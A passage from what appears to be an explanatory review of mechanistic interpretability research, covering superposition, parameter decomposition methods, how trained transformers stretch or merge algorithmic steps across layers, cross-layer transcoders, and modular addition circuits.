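Six dimensions were enough to match the original's performance. In a version with eight, the token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept separate dimensions. This version dropped the other letters because the program never distinguishes between them. The position numbers went into overlapping directions, which does little harm because a token has only one position. The token x and `is_x` also shared part of their space because they carry nearly the same information. Reducing the stream to its main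 principal components did not selectively keep the needed variables in this way.

A second compiled program sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's target position, and an attention head then moves the number there. The compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the models store the target position. The original gives each possible position its own dimension, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

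A single number t can still select the right position. For each position j, the score 2jt − j² is linear in t, and the highest score is at j = t. So the compressed model may well run the same program in outline, with the same variable at the same stage. But it doesn't run the program exactly as written, and someone who swapped the target position between runs would have to know the new encoding. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback, because the compiler's labels no longer exactly describe what the compressed model does.

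### Computing with fewer units than functions

A network can store features in superposition without computing in superposition, which means calculating more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinear units. The three-feature network only returns its inputs, and it uses a separate ReLU for each. The compressed Tracr models also kept all their original heads and MLP units.

The usual test problem is to compute the AND of every pair in a set of on-off features. With one ReLU per pair, as in the gates of the SHA transformer, 100 features require 4,950 units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a one-layer MLP that uses superposition to compute all the ANDs to within a small error.

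The idea is to give each feature a random code. In a simplified version, each of 1,000 ReLUs adds up a random tenth of the features and subtracts 1. About ten of these units include both a and b, and their average output approximates a AND b:

- If a and b are the only active features, all ten units output 1, so the average is 1.
- If only a is active, all ten output 0.
- If a and c are active, about one in ten of the units also includes c and outputs 1, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0.

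Each additional active feature adds about 0.1 to the error, so this method also needs sparse features. The same 1,000 units serve all 4,950 pairs.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, describe a construction that computes m′ outputs without error, using on the order of √m′ · log m′ units and a fixed number of layers. One such calculation can feed into the next. They also prove that any network for this kind of problem needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) units and m′ log m′ parameters. Superposition therefore reduces the number of units much more than the number of weights. Ignoring constant factors, a million functions might need only thousands of units but would still need millions of weights.

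*Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that a layer can store exponentially more features than a layer of the same size can compute, so training should strongly favor fitting computations into few units. The study's small network, trained on the all-pairs problem, learned dense circuits rather than the sparse ones used in the hand-built constructions, so those constructions did not predict the learned layout.

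### A toy model that may work by other means

A trained network can appear to compute in superposition when it doesn't. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU units to output x + relu(x) for each of 100 inputs between −1 and 1. The obvious solution computes 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignores the rest. Each ignored ReLU adds an average squared error of 1/6 to its output, so the average across all 100 outputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had an average error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 units.

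*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* offers another explanation. The network represents its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions, and a residual connection adds them directly to the output, bypassing the hidden units. The overlaps mix a little of each input into the outputs for the others. The hidden units can therefore reduce the error by undoing some of this mixing instead of computing extra ReLUs. The network's advantage grew with the strength of the mixing and vanished without it. The advantage also disappeared immediately when the researchers took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The title says "probably" because they have not fully worked out what the network does.

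Training can still find computation in superposition if the penalty for errors changes. Without the residual connection, a network that minimises squared error handles half the inputs and ignores the others. A network that minimises the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more, handles all 100 about equally well. It gives each input a code of five to seven hidden units, similar to the random codes in the hand-built constructions. Moving the activations caused by one input into the units of another input's code makes the network output the second input. A hand-designed network with similar codes, defined by its codes and three other numbers, had a loss only 12% above the trained network's. The match is close but not exact, so training also adjusted the weights in ways this simple description leaves out.

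### Telling useful weights from by-products

When features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied the consequences in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. The direct effect of an input token on a possible next token, which they call a virtual weight, is the dot product of two vectors in that space. Since the virtual weights all depend on the same 256 dimensions, training cannot set each of them independently.

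Some virtual weights are therefore by-products. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from the last token, "IN", favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other contributions outweigh it. Turner and colleagues call a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and use two measures to find such weights.

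A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that acts directly on one possible next token, it is

½w² · average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of that next token. A large weight has little effect if its target is almost impossible anyway. For example, with s = 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with probability 0.0001 scores 0.00045, while a weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.2 scores 0.08. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

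Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. This is the more direct measure, but it takes far more computation because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

Turner and colleagues rewrote the model in terms of tokens, positions and MLP features, which turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. A weight's size was a poor guide to its usefulness. One feature for Chinese text had large, helpful weights, but a feature for French word endings had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens. Effectiveness was a better guide. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness, but the most effective weights were nearly all helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one.

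Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.4. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. But performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, which is about the number of parameters in the original model.

The remaining weights are still too many to read as a circuit. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these had effects too small to distinguish from zero. About 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the total helpfulness, but it took 13.6% to provide 99%. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would make the circuit sparser, since several of their MLP features were polysemantic.

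These results make it harder to find a hand-built circuit in trained weights. In a compiled network, a large weight has a purpose and an unwanted connection is exactly zero, but in this trained model, the largest connection from a token could be a by-product. Researchers also can't simply delete that connection from the original model, because its virtual weight is a product of matrices shared with many other connections.

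### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition tries to recover separate mechanisms from shared weights. It treats all the network's parameters as one long vector θ and looks for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. It splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original parameters. The components should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible. A component can include weights from any unit or layer, and components can overlap. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, one component should contain all the weights that store it. Removing that component should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

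The three-feature network's 2×3 matrix W has an obvious decomposition into three components, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. All three components use the same two hidden dimensions. When only feature 1 is active, removing the other two components, wholly or partly, does not change the output.

APD recovered components of this kind from a trained toy model of superposition. It also found the expected mechanisms, up to a small error, in the network with 50 units for 100 functions and in a version of that network with more layers. The result for the 50-unit network is less impressive now that the network's workings are in doubt, because the expected components may not be the real ones.

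APD is also hard to use on larger networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out that each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and that the method works only within a narrow range of settings. Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ, each of which reads the input along direction v and writes its result along direction u. A matrix can have more of these pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

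For every input, SPD predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece and multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. Training penalises both changes in the network's output and high importance. If a piece has g = 0, shrinking it by any amount, along with other unimportant pieces, should therefore leave the output unchanged. SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in all the toy models from the APD study and in two harder ones where APD struggled. But the researchers already knew which pieces belonged together, which they would not know in an ordinary network.

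*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its version, VPD, also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. This makes it harder to overlook pieces when the effects of removing them together cancel out, as with the two units of the joint code in the section on split roles.

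VPD found about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needs about 205 of them at each token. Making eight times as many pieces available hardly changed how many VPD used, which suggests that it doesn't just create narrower pieces when it has room for them. Some pieces still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. VPD therefore includes a penalty that encourages it to split pieces used on many inputs.

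The decomposition is only an approximation of the model. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and all the pieces together had a loss of 2.72. Random removals raised the loss to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only the pieces marked as important gave a loss between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. A 20-step search for damaging removals changed the output moderately, but after a 160-step search the output no longer matched the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but the failure means that some pieces marked as unimportant do matter in certain combinations.

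Larger models are harder still. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compares VPD with its own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix in each of three models. A language model was given four text examples that activated a piece and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 20%. In GPT-2 small, VPD scored 37% and ASPD 68%. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have billions of parameters, VPD scored 20% and 22%, while ASPD scored 62% and 57%.

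ASPD does better partly because it learns the pieces together with features of the model's activations and checks each matrix's output instead of only the final answer. But it drops two of VPD's requirements: that the pieces add up to the original weights, and that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. Its pieces are easier to interpret and edit, but they are weaker evidence of how the original weights divide into mechanisms.

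Few mechanisms in real language models are known, so the name task in GPT-2 small is a useful test. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 of the model's weight matrices without using any information about the name-task circuit. They found pieces that matched several known parts of the circuit, including name movers and heads that detect repeated names. Head 8.6 normally steers the model away from the repeated name, and deleting a pair of its pieces strongly suppressed the attention pattern behind this behavior. The recovery is good but incomplete, since several similar pieces are still only partly understood.

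### Parts that serve many tasks

Some of the recovered pieces have a role in many different texts. In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that direct attention to the previous token and other recent ones. One matters on 96.7% of tokens and the other on 99.8%. The pair works across several attention heads, and removing its contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. A single role can therefore extend over several heads, whereas a compiler would more likely give each line of a program its own head.

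These figures show wide use, but they don't show that separate tasks depend on the same result. A more specific case is head 5.5 of GPT-2 small, an induction head. Cao and colleagues found an output piece in this head and confirmed with a separate test that it responds to induction. In the name task, the same piece is among the strongest inputs to head 8.6, where it helps mark the name that has already occurred twice. A part that is useful for copying repeated text also seems to help the model avoid repeating a name.

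The evidence for this reuse is still limited. Cao and colleagues confirmed the attention patterns inside the two heads by deleting weights, but the evidence for the connection between the heads is less direct. The decomposition is also still too coarse to show whether head 5.5 stores the exact previous token, as a hand-built induction circuit does. One piece in that head responds to any token that follows a name, not specifically to a token that follows "John".

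## One role stretched across layers, and stages merged into one

In a compiled network, the layers follow the order of the program's steps. A trained network often has more layers than its algorithm has steps, so it can spread one step over several layers, repeat it or start it late. It can also do several steps in one layer, or rearrange a long chain of steps so that many of them run in parallel. A component's layer is therefore not a reliable way to tell which stage it belongs to. The previous-token head that Claude missed in Kundu's network is an example.

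### A value built up over three layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l, and fₗ is everything that layer computes. After L layers the stream is

h_L = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + … + f_L(h_L₋₁)

Because the residual stream is a plain sum, a layer can read what any earlier layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what is already there, as the SHA transformer does with its registers.

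Suppose a network has to compute 2x + 2. One dimension of the stream holds the running value r, which starts at 0, and every layer can read x from another dimension. Three layers could do the job in any of these ways:

- Shares: the layers add x + 1, (x + 1)/2 and (x + 1)/2.
- Refinement: each layer works out how far r is from 2x + 2 and adds half the difference.
- Composition: layer 1 adds x, layer 2 adds r to itself, and layer 3 adds 2.

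With x = 3, the right answer is 8:

| Design | r after layers 1, 2, 3 | Result without layer 2 | Result with layers 2 and 3 swapped | Result if layer 2 can't read layer 1's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Refinement | 4, 6, 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Composition | 3, 6, 8 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The first two designs use a single operator across three layers. Refinement never quite reaches 8, but it partly compensates for a removed layer. Layer 2 normally adds 2, yet removing it lowers the result by only 1. The third design uses three different operators, and their order matters. All three designs have r = 6 after layer 2, so a researcher who read the running value only at that point could not tell them apart.

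### Skipping and swapping layers

Rushing and Nanda use "iterative inference" for the hypothesis that real models work mostly by refinement, with each layer treating the stream as a guess at the final output and reducing its error. On this view, several heads may be able to do the same task. The earliest of them to encounter the task does it and probably marks it as done, so removing a head could change the layer in which a step happens.

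Deleting layers is a rough way to test how much a network depends on them. Researchers had already found that image networks with residual connections keep working when layers are deleted, while similar networks without those connections do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the experiment on a transformer and found that only the loss of the first layer did serious harm.

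*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports the effects of deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, tested on a million tokens of text. The models usually kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models. Elsewhere, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. This pattern resembles layers that each do a share of the same job or refine the same result, because a swap should badly disrupt steps that depend on their order.

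But these are averages over ordinary text. A model could compose steps on the few tokens that need it, and breaking that circuit would hardly change the average. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that in earlier work, removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a multiple-choice knowledge test but a larger effect on maths. They also removed one layer's output from the input of another and found pairs in which one layer depended on the other, much as the second head of an induction circuit depends on the first.

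Large damage is also hard to interpret. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) studied a recursive language model, which runs the same layers repeatedly. Cutting it from eight steps to one raised the loss by 1.43 nats. Most of the increase came from a stream with unfamiliar statistics, an output stage calibrated for something else, and the loss of a second block of layers. Almost none came from losing the extra steps within a block. That model was undertrained, and another, trained with a varying number of steps, behaved quite differently.

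### Broad stages of inference

Lad and colleagues propose that language models go through four stages:

1. Detokenization joins nearby tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering builds up information about the context.
3. Prediction ensembling turns this information into candidate next tokens, with many components voting.
4. Residual sharpening removes leftovers that would blur the prediction.

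The evidence is a set of gradual trends. Early heads pay more attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do. From about halfway, more neurons raise the scores of particular tokens, and near the end, neurons that lower scores outnumber them. Lad and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer:

prediction at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(hₗ))

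where W_U is the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores. During the second stage, these early predictions hardly move towards the final one. The boundaries are fuzzy, several stages can overlap, and particular kinds of token may follow their own course. These are also much broader than the functional stages of an algorithm: all of a hand-built sorting program might fit inside "feature engineering".

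In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked how predictions change between layers using the tuned lens, which adds a learned translation for each layer before the output step. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions at the first layer and about a third of the final ones. About 80% of those early predictions later changed. Calling them guesses may be a stretch, because the translation is trained to match the final predictions, and when the stream contains little information about the context, the best match is a common token.

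In multiple-choice tasks, the lens showed the permitted answers rising to the top in the first half of the model, with the choice between them coming later. Gupta and colleagues also ran a patching experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. They copied the stream from a question about sentiment, where the answers are "positive" and "negative", into a run on a question with answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late layer. So the set of allowed answers does seem to be settled before the end, and in this sense the model has two stages, each many layers long.

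### Do extra layers add steps?

Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models mostly use their extra layers to make smaller corrections rather than to perform new steps. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions, relative to the size of the residual stream, dropped sharply around the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half still changed the prediction for the current token, but it had little effect on the calculations of later layers and almost none on later tokens. These layers therefore don't seem to produce intermediate results for other layers to use.

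They also calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance. If models break a hard problem into successive steps, the score should rise with difficulty. It did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. The researchers used only 20 examples per level and averaged over the answer, so they could have missed a small effect.

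Their most direct evidence for stretching comes from linear maps they trained from each layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to each layer of an independently trained 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the large model were a stretched copy of the small one. This shows that similar information is available at similar relative depths, but not that the same operators produced it.

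Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared three accounts of what depth does. In compositional assembly, each layer builds on the last to reach a higher level of abstraction. In procedural assembly, the layers take small steps along a smooth path. In ensemble averaging, many layers make similar, noisy estimates of the same change, and their errors partly cancel.

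Composition predicts that easy tokens stop changing early. In Pythia-410m, only 0.4% of tokens did, mostly the first tokens of documents, while the middle layers changed the rest by similar small amounts. In deeper models, each middle layer made a smaller change, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Successive changes also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so they don't seem to follow a smooth path.

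Depth should help by different amounts under the two remaining accounts. If each of ℓ layers estimates the whole change and contributes 1/ℓ of it, and their errors are independent, the error of the average shrinks like 1/√ℓ. Near the best prediction, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth shrinks like 1/ℓ. In fully trained toy networks that learned a smooth path, this part shrank much faster, like 1/ℓ³. When Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla language models, they got an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours averaging. However, the fit has seven free parameters, and the researchers can't rule out another mechanism with the same exponent.

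Layers can average and still form stages. Each stage may be a group of layers that share one role, so that a deeper model has larger groups rather than more roles. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia-12b should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the landmark's name and then restored the stream at one place at a time. Restoring it in either of two groups of layers could recover the answer. The earlier group gathers information about the Space Needle, and the later one extracts the city at "downtown". A person might write this as two steps, and the model has both, each spread over many layers.

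Other evidence suggests that models can use their depth to work through steps when the task demands it. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested models on short family stories. In one, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories required two to ten relations, and the answer was always a single token. In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers to the easier stories became readable a few layers before answers to the harder ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

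The effect was clearer when Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models further on the stories. Answers to longer stories then appeared later in the network. These models did worse on stories longer than any in training, perhaps because they had already used all their layers. Models in which only the attention weights were trained further did generalise to longer stories, but their answers appeared at about the same depth whatever the length. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps. So the tendency to refine may come from training on general text and not from the transformer itself.

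### Several steps in one layer

Merging is the opposite of stretching. If a program doubles a number and then adds one, a compiler may give each operation its own MLP, but a single MLP can compute 2x + 1 directly from x. The doubled number then never appears in the network.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) contains a hand-built network that makes the difference easy to see. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

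relu(a − b − 1), relu(b − a − 1), relu(c − d − 1), relu(d − c − 1)

The first two outputs of the first layer add up to 1 if a and b differ and to 0 if they are equal, and the last two do the same for c and d. The second layer adds all four and subtracts 1, so its ReLU outputs 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

One layer is enough for the same task. The function is true for four combinations of inputs, and each can have its own unit. For example, relu(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 only when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1. Adding the four units gives the answer. For all inputs between −1 and 1, both networks output relu(|a − b| + |c − d| − 3). But the merged network has no stage that computes a XOR b. When c and d are equal, all four of its units are zero, whatever a and b are.

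When a layer merges steps by listing every combination of their inputs, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) considers a loop of T steps that a network handles in √T chunks, with one layer per chunk. Unless the problem has structure to exploit, each layer must distinguish every possible chunk of input. With 64 bits and eight layers, that is 2⁸ = 256 patterns per layer, compared with 2⁶⁴ if one layer did all 64 steps.

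A transformer layer can also carry out two stages and keep the quantity passed between them, because its MLP runs after its attention. In the bracket-counting network, the attention head tallied brackets and the MLP compared the tallies. Someone who inspected the residual stream only between layers would see these two stages as one.

### Replacing a loop with parallel steps

Liu, Ash and colleagues study semiautomata, which keep one of a fixed number of states and update it after every input symbol:

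qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after t symbols, σₜ is the latest symbol, and δ is the update rule. Parity is a small example. Its states are "even" and "odd", and a 1 switches the state while a 0 leaves it unchanged. A transformer could imitate the loop with one layer per symbol, but real transformers read thousands of tokens with far fewer layers. In this study, a shortcut is a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input length.

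Take the bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0, which contain five ones, so the answer is 1 for "odd". The sequential method starts with the first bit and combines it with each of the others in turn. Its seven results are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, each of which depends on the one before. The parallel method combines neighbours:

| Level | Pairs | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
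| 2 | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1, 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The sequential and parallel methods both use seven XOR operations, but the parallel one needs only three levels. For 100 bits, the sequential method takes 99 operations in a row, while the parallel one takes seven levels.

The same idea works for every semiautomaton if the network combines changes of state instead of states. Each symbol stands for a function from old states to new ones, and applying two of these functions in a row gives another such function. The network can therefore combine symbols in pairs before it has computed the state they act on. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this with depth proportional to log T and modest width.

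For many semiautomata, the depth need not grow with T. A theorem of Krohn and Rhodes shows that the so-called solvable ones can be broken into simple counters and memory cells, and one transformer layer can simulate either. Parity needs only one layer, in which the attention head adds up the bits and the MLP checks whether the total is odd. For the remaining semiautomata, the smallest of which has 60 states, a constant-depth solution of reasonable width would disprove a widely held conjecture about the power of shallow circuits.

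Training does find shallow solutions. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers with one to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, with inputs of 100 symbols. For each semiautomaton, the best of 20 networks exceeded 99% accuracy on new inputs of the same kind, though training was unstable. The more complex semiautomata needed deeper networks, as the theory suggests. Some heads resembled parts of the constructions, such as uniform attention that adds everything up, but the researchers don't claim that the trained networks fully follow the constructions.

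### Where learned shortcuts fail

The parity networks were trained on bits that were equally likely to be 0 or 1. When Liu, Ash and colleagues changed this probability, accuracy fell and was lower for inputs with an unusual number of ones. LSTMs, a standard type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy.

These errors suggest that the networks were counting the ones. In 100 fair bits, the number of ones is nearly always between 35 and 65, so an MLP that has to decide whether a total is odd gets almost no training on a total of 80. Neither the sequential method nor the pairwise one would have this trouble, because each of their operations combines only two bits, and all four combinations are common. Liu, Ash and colleagues also attribute the errors to counting, although they did not locate the count inside the networks.

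Accuracy also dropped sharply on inputs longer than those in training. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped but did not solve the problem. The transformer stayed accurate on longer inputs and unusual counts when it wrote out each intermediate state before going on to the next and had a bias towards recent tokens. These changes turned the shortcut back into a loop, which is slower because the network has to take T steps again.

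### When only the topology has changed

A step stretched across layers keeps the quantities of the original algorithm. The shares design still ends with 2x + 2 in the stream, ready for the next operator, but takes more layers to get there. The one-layer and four-layer networks that reduced to the same three-line program differ in this harmless way. But a researcher has to test the quantity after the last layer that contributes to it. Halfway through, r is 4 or 6, neither of which is a value of any variable in the algorithm. If the next stage begins before the first is complete, there may be no single layer that holds the finished value.

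When a network merges steps, we need to check whether it still produces the intermediate values. The bracket network still produces its tallies, so it has the same stages in fewer layers. The one-layer XOR network no longer produces its intermediate values, so it doesn't run the two-step algorithm, even though its output is identical.

Parallel parity is a different algorithm because its XORs don't all produce the same quantities as the sequential method's. This is easier to dispute, since both methods use the same number of XORs and one could call them the same computation with different wiring. The sequential method computes the parity of the first two bits, the first three, and so on up to all eight. The pairwise method computes only three of those seven results, for the first two bits, the first four and all eight. It never computes the parity of the first three bits, so an experimenter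 couldn't change that value and watch the effect. Counting differs even more, since it uses no XOR at all.

Blass and colleagues argued that how much this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who needs correct parities of eight bits can use any of the three methods, but someone predicting errors on unusual inputs needs to know whether the method is counting or one of the other two.

### Treating a persistent feature as one object

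Stretching complicates circuit diagrams. Researchers often describe activations with a sparse dictionary, a long list of learned features of which only a few are active at once. If every layer has its own dictionary, a feature that stays in the residual stream appears again in each one. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give an example in which two features combine into a third over a few layers. Separate dictionaries would list 13 features, most of them copies, with many arrows between them, although three features would be enough.

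Their solution, the crosscoder, learns one list for all layers. It computes the feature strengths f from every layer's activations aₗ and then reconstructs each layer from the same f:

f = relu(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)

aₗ ≈ Dₗf + cₗ

The matrices Eₗ and Dₗ and the constants b and cₗ are learned. Because each layer has its own Dₗ, a feature can point in a different direction in each layer and still count as one feature, as long as it is active on the same inputs. This mattered in an 18-layer model, where most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions drifted considerably even where they remained strong, so the layers were not just passing the features along.

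A feature that looks stretched across layers in the dictionary may be quite local in the model. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found that a typical crosscoder feature is written into many layers, but only one or two layers effectively determine when it is active. Lindsey and colleagues themselves warned that a diagram with these shared features probably differs from the model's own chain of causes.

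Cross-layer transcoders carry a greater risk because researchers use them to trace circuits. A transcoder imitates an MLP with sparse features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes the cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined two publicly available cross-layer transcoders and found that features which don't match a single neuron generally send more than 80% of their output to later layers, as measured by the size of their weights.

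Such a feature may describe one role stretched over many layers, or it may skip real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on the two-layer XOR network, whose steps are known. The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, and four of them detected the four true combinations, as in the merged network above. The transcoder therefore described a merged algorithm that the network doesn't run. A transcoder with separate features for each layer kept the second step.

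The usual training penalty encourages the mistake. It discourages active features, but adds almost nothing when an active feature writes to more layers. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output weights taken as one vector, so one feature writing with strength 1 to four layers incurs a penalty of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would incur 4. Adding up the lengths layer by layer, as Lindsey and colleagues did for their crosscoders, would remove this difference. One reader of the online version of the XOR study tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the active features were distributed over the layers.

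The same study found signs of the problem in language models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to conflicting explanations of how the model completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with "sell". The cross-layer circuit looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer circuit also included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing that feature changed "sell" to "selling". Suppressing it had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up, so the feature is unlikely to be specific to memorised text.

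That favours the per-layer account in this case, but nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and per-layer transcoders can be wrong too. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread built a network that computes absolute values, and its transcoder gives the right outputs by a different mechanism. A better test is to block the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote, as in the last column of the first table. Shares and refinement survive the block, but composition fails. The test is easy in the XOR network because every quantity has its own place in the stream. In a language model, a researcher would first need to find the intermediate quantity, which a cross-layer transcoder may have left out.

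## Modular addition: one algorithm or several?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a twelve-hour clock, four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, and in general (a + b) mod n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n. Researchers have analyzed many networks trained on this task and agree on most of what the networks contain. They disagree about whether the networks run several algorithms or one algorithm in several layouts, and both sides have drawn evidence from some of the same networks.

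Modular addition attracted attention because of grokking, in which a small network gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then much later suddenly starts getting the new ones right too. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one-layer transformers had learned by that point. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), the networks placed the numbers on circles and added their angles.

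### Adding angles

Take n = 59 and space the numbers 0 to 58 evenly around a circle, about 6.1 degrees apart. The number a has the angle θₐ = 2πa/59 and sits at the point

Eₐ = (cos θₐ, sin θₐ)

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum wraps around automatically because 59 steps make a full turn. A network can also use a frequency f, which places the number a at angle 2πfa/59. At frequency 17, for example, consecutive numbers are 17 places apart on the circle. There are 29 different frequencies for n = 59, since f and 59 − f give the same circle in opposite directions. Nanda and colleagues found three to eight frequencies in a network, each with its own circle, and confirmed their account with ablations. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar check for n = 31. Keeping a network's strongest frequencies preserved more accuracy than keeping random ones in all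 five networks trained with each of two learning rules.

Also in 2023, Andrey Gromov wrote down the weights of a network that solves the task using hidden units that square their input. Suppose a unit's input is cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + χ), where φ and χ are fixed shifts called phases. Its square contains the product

2 cos(θₐ + φ) cos(θ_b + χ) = cos(θₐ + θ_b + φ + χ) + cos(θₐ − θ_b + φ − χ)

The first term on the right contains the angle of the sum. If each unit has an output weight of cos(θ_c + φ + χ) for each possible answer c, and the phases vary independently across many units, the unwanted terms cancel on average. This leaves a score proportional to cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest at the right answer.

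Other hand-built versions use different units. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that ReLU networks with random phases almost surely become perfectly accurate as their width grows. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a network that needs only two units because each applies a sine instead of a ReLU. One unit can multiply a + b by 2π/n and take the sine, and the other can compute the cosine.

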